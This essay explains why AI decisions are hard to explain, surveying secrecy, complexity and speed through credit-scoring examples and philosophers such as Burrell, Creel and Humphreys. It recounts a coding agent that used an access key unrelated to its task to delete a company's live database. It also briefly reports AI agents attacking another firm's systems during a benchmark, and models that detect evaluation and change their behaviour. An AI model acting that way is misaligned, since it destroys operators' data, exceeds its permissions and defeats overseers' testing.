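# Why AI decisions are hard to explain: speed, complexity and secrecy

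## What there is to explain when a machine decides

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now score loan applications, block card payments, answer questions in ordinary language and run commands on other people's computers. When a system produces a surprising result, somebody usually wants to know why, but often nobody can explain it, including the engineers who built the system. Beisbart (2026) notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even computer scientists struggle to understand why a given input leads to a certain output. This condition is usually called opacity, meaning that someone who needs to know how a system reached a result cannot find out.

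People generally attribute the difficulty of explaining AI decisions to three causes. The computation is too fast and too large for anyone to follow, what the system learned does not break down into the kind of reasons a person would give, and the firms that own the systems withhold information. How much each cause matters depends on the kind of system and on what the person asking wants to know.

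### Written rules and learned rules

The simplest case is a program whose rules a person wrote. Suppose a lender's programmer wrote one rule, to refuse any application where the monthly repayment would exceed 40 percent of the applicant's monthly income. An applicant who earns 2,000 a month and would repay 900 is refused, and anyone who can read the rule can explain why, since 900 is 45 percent of 2,000. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes ordinary software from modern AI by noting that an ordinary program does something because a human specifically programmed it to.

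With a credit-scoring model, the lender's engineers choose the form of the calculation and leave the numbers in it blank. Say the form is a weighted sum:

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Here x₁ to x₂₀ are twenty facts about the applicant (income, missed payments, years at the current address) and the w's are the blanks. A computer fills them in from records of past loans. It starts with arbitrary values, scores a past borrower, and compares the score with what that borrower went on to do. It then shifts each w slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error and moves to the next borrower, repeating the process many thousands of times. This procedure is called training. The numbers it sets are the parameters, and the formula with those numbers filled in is the model. Running the model on a new applicant is called inference, which doesn't change the parameters.

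People can still read a model like this. If the parameter for missed payments is −35, each missed payment lowers the applicant's score by 35 points. But nobody at the lender chose that number, and the only explanation for it is that it fitted the past loans.

Working systems tend to be bigger. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a payment-fraud model made of 250 decision trees, each a branching series of at most six yes-or-no tests on the transaction. Each tree produces a number, and the model adds up the 250 numbers. A payment can therefore go through up to 1,500 tests, and the system has 200 milliseconds for everything, including an explanation. An engineer with the model file could print all 1,500 results afterwards, but would still have to work out what they mean together.

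A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on the result. The model's parameters, or "weights", are mostly the strengths of the connections between units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts their number in the billions or trillions. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a series of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Suppose a lender feeds in an applicant's file and asks for a recommendation. The decision happens when the software picks "decline" instead of "approve". Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, so thousands of tokens may come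 between the file and that one word.

Customers seldom use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. If such a system includes a filter, a refusal may come from the filter rather than the language model.

An agent is a system that acts. Software around the model runs some of the model's output as commands and adds the results to the model's next input. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds. Each round's input may contain results from earlier rounds, so an action at the end can depend on a file that the agent opened near the beginning.

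### What the engineers know

The engineers behind a language model know a great deal about it. They chose its architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), the broad type of training data, and the algorithm that adjusted the parameters. They have a file containing every parameter value. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, points out that they can describe the system's error rates even when they cannot say exactly why a specific input produced a specific output. They can also record the intermediate numbers that the network computes for any input on the way to the next token.

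They mostly lack the step from those numbers to a pattern that someone could state. In the weighted sum, the parameter for missed payments has a meaning because it multiplies a named fact. A language model has no such parameter. Whatever it has learned about missed payments is spread over a great many units, many of which are also active when it handles a cake recipe. This is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it technically challenging to isolate which parts of a model are responsible for a specific behaviour. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, concedes the same about its own work in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which says that its engineers design the rules of training but nobody designs the specific behaviours that emerge.

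Researchers often compare training a model to gardening. Amodei likens it to growing a plant, where the grower controls the water, light and trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Watten­berg of Harvard asks how a tomato plant works when all the gardener did was water it and weed around it. The comparison fits the learned mechanism well enough, but it understates what engineers can know and control. Unlike a gardener with a plant, they have a complete list of the model's parts with the exact state of each, and can run the same model under the same conditions twice.

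### Four questions in one "why"

Someone who asks "Why did it do that?" may want to know any of at least four things: what happened, what in the input made the difference, what internal process produced the output, or whether the decision was justified. An incident from April 2026 shows how much the answers can differ.

On April 24, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, PocketOS founder Jer Crane published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), which describes what happened down to the exact command. The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the software when it ran into a login credential that did not match. It found an access key in a file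 unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway, the company hosting the database, a single request that deleted a storage volume in nine seconds.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026). It includes the same request and adds that Railway's interface carried it out because the key was valid. The two accounts differ on other points. Crane wrote that Railway gave customers no way to limit what a key could do, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower keys existed and that this one had the widest access possible. Crane also thought that three months of data might be gone for good, but Railway later recovered it. First accounts of an incident can be wrong, but logs and documentation can settle disagreements like these.

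Identifying which part of the input made the difference is harder. The mismatched credential, the stray key and the wording of the agent's safety rules could each have done so. Reasoning alone shows that the key mattered, because Railway would have rejected the request without a valid one. Only a trial could show whether a differently worded rule would have stopped the agent, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports one.

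Neither account offers direct evidence of the process inside the model. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", which is an inference from its behaviour. Crane asked the agent for its reasons and received a list of the rules it had violated. The same model generated that reply after the event, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026) cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation.

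Yet almost anyone can tell that the deletion was unjustified, because nobody had asked for it and the agent had not checked what the volume contained. The rule that the agent quoted against itself forbids destructive *git* commands, which concern stored versions of code, so it may not strictly cover a database, but that hardly affects the verdict. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which takes credit scoring as its example, distinguishes how someone arrives at a decision from how they justify it. It notes that the factors that sway legal decision-makers can differ from the reasons they then present. Knowing how a decision was reached also doesn't show that it was justified. If a clerk leaves a digit out of an applicant's income, an engineer might trace the resulting refusal through every step of the scoring model, and the refusal would still be wrong.

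Zednik (2019) argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that people with different stakes in an AI system need different kinds of knowledge about it. He builds on the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes and why from the procedure it follows and from the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. An engineer whose fraud model keeps blocking honest customers wants to know how the model reaches its outputs, or at least the pattern in its errors. An investigator starts from what happened. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on explanation methods, notes that someone the system has turned down may ask why the outcome occurred or what could change it. These questions are mostly about the input, though a complaint about fairness often comes with them.

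Regulators care about justification, and they need the other answers to judge it. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions and so keeps opaque models out. In the payment-fraud case, *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* lists two things regulators and compliance officers want: tamper-evident logs and the ability to reconstruct the reasoning behind any blocked payment. With 250 decision trees, the log and the model file together meet both demands, at least in the sense that an engineer can recover every test. A log of a language model's inputs and outputs provides only a record of events.

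### The claim that nobody can reconstruct the decision

Reconstruction means establishing afterwards what a system received, computed and did in one case. Some people hold that speed, scale and concealment together prevent it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the argument from speed before most of today's techniques existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he granted that people may be able to comprehend any machine they build "sooner or later", but they might understand it only long after it had finished, when criticism could no longer change anything. Wiener had in mind programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours, could beat the person who had programmed them. He thought their designers lost any effective grasp of many of the stages by which the machine reached its conclusions.

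Scale makes a large network's decisions harder to explain, because a person could not check every step of its computation, however patiently they examined any single one. The philosopher Paul Humphreys uses the term "epistemic opacity" for cases where a person does not know all the steps of a process that matter to whether its result is justified.

Concealment is another obstacle, and Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, treats it as separate from the opacity that comes with machine learning itself. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much the developers of large models disclose each year, found that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and computing power were among the subjects developers disclosed least about. The 2025 edition also added new indicators and scored some companies for the first time, so part of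 the drop may come from these changes, though 40 is still a low score.

The case that AI decisions are hard to explain is strongest when speed, complexity and secrecy block each other's remedies. Recording everything a fast system does lets people review it slowly, but a large system can leave more records than people can read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the outside investigators had so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". Experts with good tools can help with the problem of scale, but those outside the firm cannot use their tools on a model they do not have. A court or regulator can order disclosure, but it may then receive a file of several hundred billion numbers, which brings back the problem of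 scale.

The claim holds, though, only if the obstacles apply to the same decision and to the question the person is asking. In the PocketOS case, it fails for the question of what happened, because Crane had the command within about a day. It looks much stronger for the question of what went on inside Claude Opus 4.6. Crane did not have the model's parameters, and a small software company could not have used them to work out why the agent chose to delete a volume.

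### The steps of a reconstruction

Anyone who wants to test the claim on a single decision, whether a refused loan or a deleted database, can take it in roughly this order:

1. Diagnose the obstacle: does a firm hold the missing information, or does nobody have it?
2. Follow the events, putting inputs, outputs and actions in sequence however quickly they went by.
3. Obtain the records from the firm, and the system itself if possible.
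4. Rerun the decision with the same model and the same input, and see whether the same output comes back.
5. Explain the decision from its inputs, for instance by changing the applicant's income and watching the score.
6. Check that explanation against the model, because a plausible account can still misdescribe what the model did.
7. Consider whether a simpler model, one whose whole rule a person can inspect and apply by hand, would have done the job.
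8. Look inside the network for the learned pattern behind the output.
9. Ask the model for its reasons, and work out how much the answer is worth as evidence.

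## Finding out whether secrecy or complexity stands in the way

Someone reconstructing a decision needs to know early on whether a firm is withholding the explanation or nobody has one. Opacity by secrecy would end if the holder of the information disclosed it, and a court can order that disclosure, for example by requiring a lender to hand over its scoring formula. Opacity by complexity remains even for an expert with full access to the system, so there may be no explanation for a court to order anyone to hand over.

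### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

The distinction between secrecy and complexity owes a lot to the sociologist Jenna Burrell, whose 2016 paper *How the machine thinks* describes three ways an algorithm can be opaque. A company or government may conceal how it works. The person examining it may not be able to read code. Or the way machine learning works may not match the way people reason. Training is optimisation in many dimensions, one for each parameter, and nothing in it favours steps that make sense to a person.

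Burrell illustrated the mismatch with two small systems that she could inspect completely. One was a neural network that reads handwritten digits. It takes the brightness of every pixel in a small image, combines these numbers in a middle layer, and gives each of the ten digits a score. Burrell could draw the parameters of each middle-layer unit as a small picture showing which pixels raised the unit's output and which lowered it. A person explaining how to tell a 7 from a 1 would probably mention the horizontal bar at the top. But the units did not correspond to features like a bar, a closed oval or a diagonal line, and the pictures had no pattern that a person would recognise.

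The other system was a spam filter that treats an email as a "bag of words", recording which words occur but not their order. Training gives each word a weight, and the filter marks a message as spam if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. Burrell could list the words by weight, and "our" and "click" came near the top. She could also take a single message, a version of the Nigerian scam in which a stranger promises a share of a fortune, and see which words had raised its spam score. People recognise this kind of email because they have met the story before, but the filter has nothing that corresponds to the story, only weights for mostly ordinary words.

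The spam filter is less opaque than the digit network. We can identify exactly which words tipped its total, though that doesn't resemble a reason. In the digit network, the middle layer mixes the pixels, so the effect of one pixel depends on the others and nobody can look it up in a list.

### Pasquale's narrower definition

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale uses "opacity" to mean "remediable incomprehensibility". He describes three ways firms hide their methods. Real secrecy is a barrier such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy is a duty not to tell, like a bank employee's. Obfuscation is an attempt to conceal something after secrecy has failed, for instance by answering a request for information with 30 million pages. In all three cases somebody knows the answer or could find it, so the opacity can be remedied. A footnote, drawing on the writer G. K.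 Chesterton, calls the irremediably unknown a mystery, which people can grow wiser about but cannot solve.

This definition suits Pasquale's subject, which was mainly credit scoring, search engines and finance. He thought complexity mattered less than secrecy at technology companies, although he also listed the scale of their methods as an obstacle. But the definition doesn't cover Burrell's digit network. Nobody was hiding anything about it, and "mystery" seems too strong a word for something researchers can take apart and study. Applied to AI in general, Pasquale's definition would make every unexplained output look like the result of a company's choice.

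### What insiders can still fail to know

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside both concealment and lack of skill, and considers what skilled people can fail to know about systems they build or use themselves. She separates three kinds of knowledge:

- Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm, meaning the high-level rule that turns inputs into outputs.
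- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that rule.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one particular run, including the hardware and the input data.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. An engineer may know the rule behind the lender's score (35 points off for each missed payment) without knowing that the software reads a blank income field as zero. An engineer who knows both may still not know that a clerk left out a digit on the day in question.

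Her own examples come mostly from science. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages. They discovered coding errors previously unknown to the field only when they compared the results. They knew the algorithm but not how the code implemented it. On telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip individual bits in the stored data. Neither the algorithm nor the code contains that error, so an investigator can find it only by examining the run.

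The scheme fits ordinary programs better than neural networks. A network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and anything resembling a rule is in the parameters. Creel points out that someone with the input and the parameters could trace every unit's response to an image, at least in a smaller network, and still not see how much each unit contributed or why the network classified the image correctly. She counts this as a lack of functional transparency, because the engineers know the training algorithm but not the algorithm that training produced.

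### Why designers cannot say how a network came to be as it is

Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that how a network learns is also opaque, so an investigator may not get around this problem by studying its training. They use "learning opacity" for researchers' lack of understanding of how a network's parameters change during training, and they attribute it to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature.

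One is sensitivity to starting conditions. Stein and Raidl illustrate it with a formula from population biology, in which each number in a series determines the next:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

The tenth step gives about 0.530 when the starting value is 0.51 and about 0.996 when it is 0.52. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which a neural network learned its task when the engineers drew its random starting parameters from one range but failed to learn at all when they drew them from another. In a different experiment, the choice changed the error rate on new examples by up to 12 percent.

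Feedback is another. A single training step changes each parameter like this:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error rises as wᵢ rises, and ε sets the step size. The slope for one parameter depends on the current values of potentially all the others, so every adjustment affects the slopes for the next adjustments across the network. Stein and Raidl suspect this is partly why researchers have no workable theory of how individual parameters develop in realistic networks and have to rely on experiments instead.

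Training is also sensitive to the data and to the order in which the network receives them. In an experiment by Koh and Liang, an invisible change to one training image flipped the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. The change was a deliberate attack, so ordinary noise in the data may have less effect. But the experiment shows that looking through the training data may not reveal which item matters.

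Stein and Raidl concede that the designers have full access. The training program, its settings and the data give a complete and accurate description of what happens. But designers cannot predict even roughly what a choice will do, and in practice they often guess and adjust.

### Whether some of this is irreducible

Stein and Raidl conclude from this that some opacity in machine learning may be impossible to remove, since removing the three properties would fundamentally change how these systems learn. The experiments they rely on date from 2009 to 2019 and concern image classifiers. The experiments on starting values also compare different ways of drawing those values, and switching between these is a much bigger change than altering one value slightly.

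Newer work has tried the smaller change, and the result supports them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of an image-recognition network early in training, altered a single parameter in one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. The copies became different networks, and the difference remained even after the units of one were rearranged to match the other. The same kind of alteration had much less effect when made after only 0.5 percent of the training. Wider networks and a slower build-up of the step size made training steadier, but even together they did not eliminate the effect, and Kwok and colleagues leave open whether other settings could.

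Results for language models are more mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes. Within a size, the runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. Training went through the same phases nearly every time, and accuracy was similar, with only two clear outliers. But models of the same size often gave different answers to the same question. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the disagreement probably comes from weak models guessing, as the largest had only 410 million parameters. Still, if loan decisions behaved like these test questions, two equally accurate models could disagree about an applicant only because their seeds differed.

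This dependence on chance may fade as models get larger. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different random seeds. During training, the models first became more alike, then drew apart, and then, if they were large enough, slowly converged again. Larger models went through this last stage faster.

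How much this supports the claim depends on what "irreducible" means. Boge and Paul Grünke extend Humphreys's idea of epistemic opacity by distinguishing two stronger forms. A process is essentially opaque if a person *cannot* know everything about it that matters, and fundamentally opaque if no one can. Training is clearly opaque to its designers and, because it takes so many steps, probably essentially opaque. But the evidence doesn't show that it is fundamentally opaque. In nature, sensitivity to starting conditions prevents prediction because nobody can measure the starting point exactly. A developer who saved the seed, the code and the data knows the starting point exactly, and can in principle repeat the training with one change to see its effect, although this would be extremely expensive for a large model.

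Stein and Raidl also say that learning opacity is not a matter of cognitive limitation. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues similarly that some opacity in computational methods does not come from the limits of the person looking. But Stein and Raidl's claim fits poorly with their own measure of understanding, which is whether a researcher can foresee the general character of a result without calculating it exactly, because that depends on the researcher. A better theory might also reduce the opacity. Stein and Raidl suggest describing training at a coarser level, and the regular phases that van der Wal and colleagues found look like a start on that. So the evidence gives much more support to the claim that learning opacity is hard to reduce than to the claim that it is irreducible.

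Learning opacity affects some questions about a decision more than others. An applicant who asks why the lender refused a loan can get a full answer from a weighted sum, even if nobody can say how training arrived at −35 for missed payments. But explaining why the model penalises missed payments so heavily requires knowing how training produced that number.

### The full-disclosure test

Secrecy is the obstacle if an expert could answer the person's question after receiving everything the firm holds, including the parameters, code, training data, logs and any instructions the firm adds to a customer's request. If the expert still couldn't answer, the obstacle is usually complexity, but it can also be a missing record. For example, if a lender never saved the information its model received about an applicant, neither disclosure nor expertise will recover it.

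The test assumes an expert, which rules out lack of skill as the obstacle. It also has to start from a particular question about the system, because the obstacle can differ from one question to another.

Suppose a lender uses a secret points table. Everyone starts with 600 points, loses 35 for each missed payment and gains 5 for each year at the current address, and the lender approves anyone with at least 560. An applicant with two missed payments and three years at the same address gets 600 − 70 + 15 = 545, and the lender refuses. The applicant can only guess at the reason. If the lender disclosed the table, simple arithmetic would show that one fewer missed payment would have given 580 and an approval, so secrecy is almost the only obstacle to explaining the decision. Disclosure might leave only the choice of 35 points unexplained, if whoever set it left no record.

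Some American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes it as a statistical model that any reviewer with the right training could assess if the vendor did not protect it as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the scores even though it could not verify the method, but it required written warnings and ruled out letting a score determine the sentence. Even without access to the formula, the news organisation ProPublica was able to compare scores with what happened later, and found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Publishing the formula would not settle whether the scores are fair. As Creel notes, such tools often rely on past arrests, and if the police arrest one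 group more often for the same conduct, the data will contain a bias that reading the code cannot reveal.

Secrecy is little of the obstacle with an open-weight language model, whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. If a lender runs one on its own computers and the model answers "decline", an outside expert can examine the model as closely as the developer's engineers could, and can edit the applicant's file to see whether the answer changes. But the expert then has the same difficulty as those engineers in getting from the network's numbers to a pattern that someone could state. Further disclosure would help little, because this difficulty comes from the model's complexity.

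Open weights do not remove all secrecy. A developer can publish the parameters but withhold the training data, and outsiders must then rely on the developer to find out what the model learned from. Van der Wal and colleagues also published the data, in the order each model received them, along with 154 saved versions from each training run. With these, a researcher can find roughly when in training a model changed its answer to a question, but finding out why it changed is harder.

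Both kinds of opacity apply to a closed language model, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The California Law Review article *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* notes that proprietary systems can be technically complex, legally protected as trade secrets and invisible to outsiders at the same time. The best approach is to divide the question. The firm can probably tell from its own records whether it added a hidden instruction about certain applicants, whether a separate filter blocked the answer and which version of the model was running, so the obstacle to learning these things is secrecy. How the parameters turned the file into "decline" would be hard to explain even if the firm published everything, because the obstacle there is complexity. Secrecy also stops outsiders from attempting even the partial analysis they could do on an open-weight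 model.

Rost goes further, claiming that the most capable models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, with an accuracy approaching 80 percent, and that they change their behaviour in response. An evaluator with the parameters and the training logs may therefore still be unable to tell what a model will do once it is in use. This is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to release a model. It matters less for someone reconstructing a past decision, because the input and output are already fixed.

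Outsiders can't carry out the full-disclosure test on a closed model because they don't have what the firm holds, but they can study the most similar open-weight model. If researchers can answer a kind of question about that model, they could presumably answer it about the closed one if they had the same access. A firm that says its parameters would be useless to anyone should then have to explain what makes its model different.

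### When one kind passes for the other

A firm that says nobody can explain a decision is sometimes telling the truth, but it may also say this to avoid disclosing what it knows. A lender might truthfully say that no one understands every step inside its model, and leave out that a manager had set a rule refusing everyone in the applicant's postcode. The applicant's best response is to ask a narrower question, such as whether any fixed rule applied to the case, because the lender can answer that however complex its model is.

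Pasquale gives an example from finance. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, called modern markets "unredeemably opaque" and said that no one, including regulators, could get more than a glimpse of their workings. Pasquale observes that if this is true, leaving the markets alone seems the only reasonable policy. But if financiers keep their dealings opaque on purpose, the case for deregulation looks much weaker. Lo (2022), in *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning*, worries similarly that people in power may use an AI model's opacity to justify a biased result.

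Firms can also create complexity deliberately. Pasquale says complexity is sometimes a natural result of modern business but is frequently "contrived for no good end". When governments demanded plainer disclosure, he writes, financiers responded with more complicated transactions. Even an expert given full disclosure of such a transaction might not understand it, so the test would point to complexity, even though someone chose to make the transaction complex. So it is also worth asking whether the firm could have done the same job with something simpler.

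Complexity can also be mistaken for secrecy. A firm that cites trade secrecy when it refuses to explain a decision may have no explanation to give. A court could then spend two years forcing the firm to hand over documents and learn very little from them.

Disclosure orders, access for auditors and exceptions to trade-secret law can reduce secrecy, and Rost thinks ordinary legal reform can supply them. They do little about complexity, for which the options are to develop better methods of analysis, accept a partial answer or use a simpler system. Stein and Raidl suspect that the search for ways to reduce opacity may be a "pipe dream" except where developers design models from the outset so that people can interpret them. Pasquale wants regulators to limit complexity when it brings no substantial gain in efficiency.

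The remedy for a lack of skill is to train or hire people. Rost's example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Its reviewers can assess any one device, but the agency is losing staff while the number of devices grows. More disclosure from manufacturers would only increase the reviewers' workload.

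## Whether speed alone puts a decision beyond explanation

A language model computes far too fast for anyone to follow, even an investigator with full access to it. Wiener feared that machines would act too fast for people to criticize them in time, and Humphreys later made a stricter argument about what people can know of a fast computation. If speed put decisions beyond explanation, there would be little point in collecting records or developing better methods of analysis.

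### Humphreys's argument

Humphreys was writing about computer simulations in science, such as climate models, rather than AI. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), he called a simulation opaque when most of its steps are not open to direct inspection. Thagard's review of the book says this can happen because the process is too fast for people to follow in detail or because no explicit algorithm links its inputs to its outputs. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), Humphreys tied epistemic opacity to what a particular person knows at a particular time. He also added a stronger form. A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the ones that matter to whether the result is justified. An engineer who hasn't read a program's code may read it tomorrow,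 which would remove ordinary epistemic opacity but not the essential kind. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, adds that both kinds come in degrees, because how much a person knows and how much there is to know about a process both vary.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A process is essentially opaque to people if their nature prevents them from knowing every element that matters to whether its result is justified.
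2. Most simulations are so fast and so complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand the process.
3. The steps that people cannot reproduce include some that matter to whether the result is justified.
4. Most simulations are therefore essentially opaque to people.

Humphreys thinks it is irrelevant that a person with unlimited time and paper could do everything the computer does, since nobody has unlimited time. He also notes that a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for prediction, so a computation's usefulness depends partly on how long it takes.

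Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that nobody can explain a simulation's result. That conclusion would also need the premise that explaining a result requires knowing every step behind it. Humphreys does not assert this, and in his 2004 book he accepted that ignoring some details can improve understanding.

### Two million years of arithmetic

The second premise fits language models at least as well as it fits climate models. Suppose a lender asks a model with 70 billion parameters for a 500-token assessment of a loan application. For each token, the model uses each parameter about once, multiplying it by another number and adding the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter:

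2 × 70,000,000,000 × 500 = 70,000,000,000,000

This is 7 × 10¹³ operations, not counting those needed to process the application itself. A person doing one every second, without sleeping, would need about 2.2 million years.

If all 8 billion people on Earth shared the calculation equally, each would have 8,750 operations to do, which would take less than two and a half hours at one per second. They still wouldn't know why the model had recommended refusing the loan, because each person would have only a page of sums, and the combined result would be only the recommendation the lender already had.

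Slowing the computer down would not help either. On a machine a million times slower, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take almost four months, and it would be just as hard to explain. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish two problems. A person may be unable to *access* the steps, because the computer generates and discards them too quickly, or unable to *survey* them, because there are too many to check. Engineers can deal with the first problem by saving a model's intermediate numbers as it runs, or by running it again to recover them, although a rerun does not always give the same answer. Even with careful records, there would still be too many steps for a person to check.

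Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes between inspecting a decision in real time and inspecting it later. It states that neither users nor engineers can survey a language model's steps in real time, but says only that doing so afterwards is "by no means obvious" in every context that matters.

### A sorting program of the same length

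A sorting program can do as much work and still be easy to explain. Merge sort, a standard way to put a list in order, repeatedly splits a list of names in half until each pile holds one name. It then merges the piles in pairs. To merge two piles, it compares their top names, takes whichever comes first in the alphabet, and repeats until both piles are empty. A list of n names needs about n × log₂ n comparisons, where log₂ n is the number of halvings that take n down to one. For 1.7 trillion names, that is about 7 × 10¹³ comparisons, as many as the operations in the loan assessment.

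Nobody could check those comparisons one by one, but a few sentences can explain why they put the names in order. A pile of one name is already in order. If two piles are in order, the earliest name left must be at the top of one of them, so always taking the earlier top name produces a merged pile that is also in order. So every pile is in order at every stage, including the last. This reasoning is called mathematical induction, and Durán and Formanek mention it as one way mathematicians prove statements about infinitely many numbers without trying each one. A bug or a hardware fault could still put a name in the wrong place, but anyone who compared it with its neighbours would notice.

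So the number of steps cannot be the whole obstacle. The sorting program has a short description that covers all of its steps. The language model lacks one, and this must be part of why it is hard to explain.

A neural network also has a short description of a sort. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the number on. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) accepts that such networks are fully transparent in this mathematical sense, but points out that nobody can, in general, interpret the mathematics in terms of what the network represents. The description of merge sort explains why the finished list is in order, but the description of the network cannot explain why the model declined a loan, because it would be equally true if the model had approved it.

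Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar gap. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists can describe the water without the tape because they already have those concepts. Researchers have far fewer such concepts for what happens inside a language model. Humphreys later put more weight on this problem. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he described neural networks as having "representational opacity", because they may internally represent aspects of the world that people are not used to and perhaps cannot interpret.

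Since 1976, mathematicians have dealt with proofs too long for anyone to check. That year, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and their program examined more than 1,000 configurations. Duede and Davey argue in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the two men still knew the theorem to be true by reasoning alone, because the program only automated steps that a human mathematician would take. They think the opacity of language models hinders this kind of knowledge, and they propose attaching a separate program that checks proofs the way a person would.

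### Checking every step without understanding the result

The philosopher Claus Beisbart objects in *Opacity thought through* (2021) that Humphreys's definition is unclear and too narrow. He asks which elements of a computation count as relevant. If they are large, such as the state of the simulated climate at the end of each year, a scientist can look at them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are small, such as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Either way, the objection casts doubt on the third premise of the argument.

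Durán and Formanek suggest treating the computation as a long argument and its relevant elements as the steps that justify the conclusion. A computation is then opaque if people can't access and check all of those steps. Beisbart thinks this is probably what Humphreys meant, but that it leaves out much of what makes a simulation hard to understand.

He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation and has checked every computation in it. She may know that a variable rose above 1 at some step, and that it was above 0.8 one step earlier, without grasping that the second fact helps explain the first. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone differently. Susan has all the knowledge that Humphreys's definition requires, but the simulation is still opaque to her in the ordinary sense.

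Beisbart's other example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which consists of a grid of squares, each live or dead. At every turn, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. Anyone can learn these rules quickly and check a single turn by hand. But it is often very hard to understand why a starting pattern ends up as it does, and the usual way to find out is to run it. So a process can be hard to explain even if it has few rules and we can check each step.

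Beisbart proposes instead that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why it produces its results. Knowing why can be fairly easy. One climate model predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can explain this figure by citing the starting conditions, the model's equations and evidence that the computer solved them correctly, without going through the arithmetic. Understanding is harder because it includes being able to say how the figure would change if, for instance, the model represented clouds differently.

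A language model is harder to explain than the climate model in both respects. Climate scientists wrote equations about air and water and can cite them in an explanation, but nobody wrote equations about creditworthiness for the lender's language model. There may also be no account of how training produced the parameters, since Stein and Raidl's learning opacity affects even the people who designed the training. For someone asking about a loan, the useful part of Beisbart's proposal is the ability to answer "what if" questions. An investigator can sometimes answer these by changing the application and running the model again, and the model's speed helps because each run takes seconds.

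### Trusting a result without an explanation

People often have good reason to believe results they cannot explain. Durán and Formanek accept that most computations in science are essentially opaque, but argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable computation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapted the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good, and the person drinking it does not need to know how the machine works.

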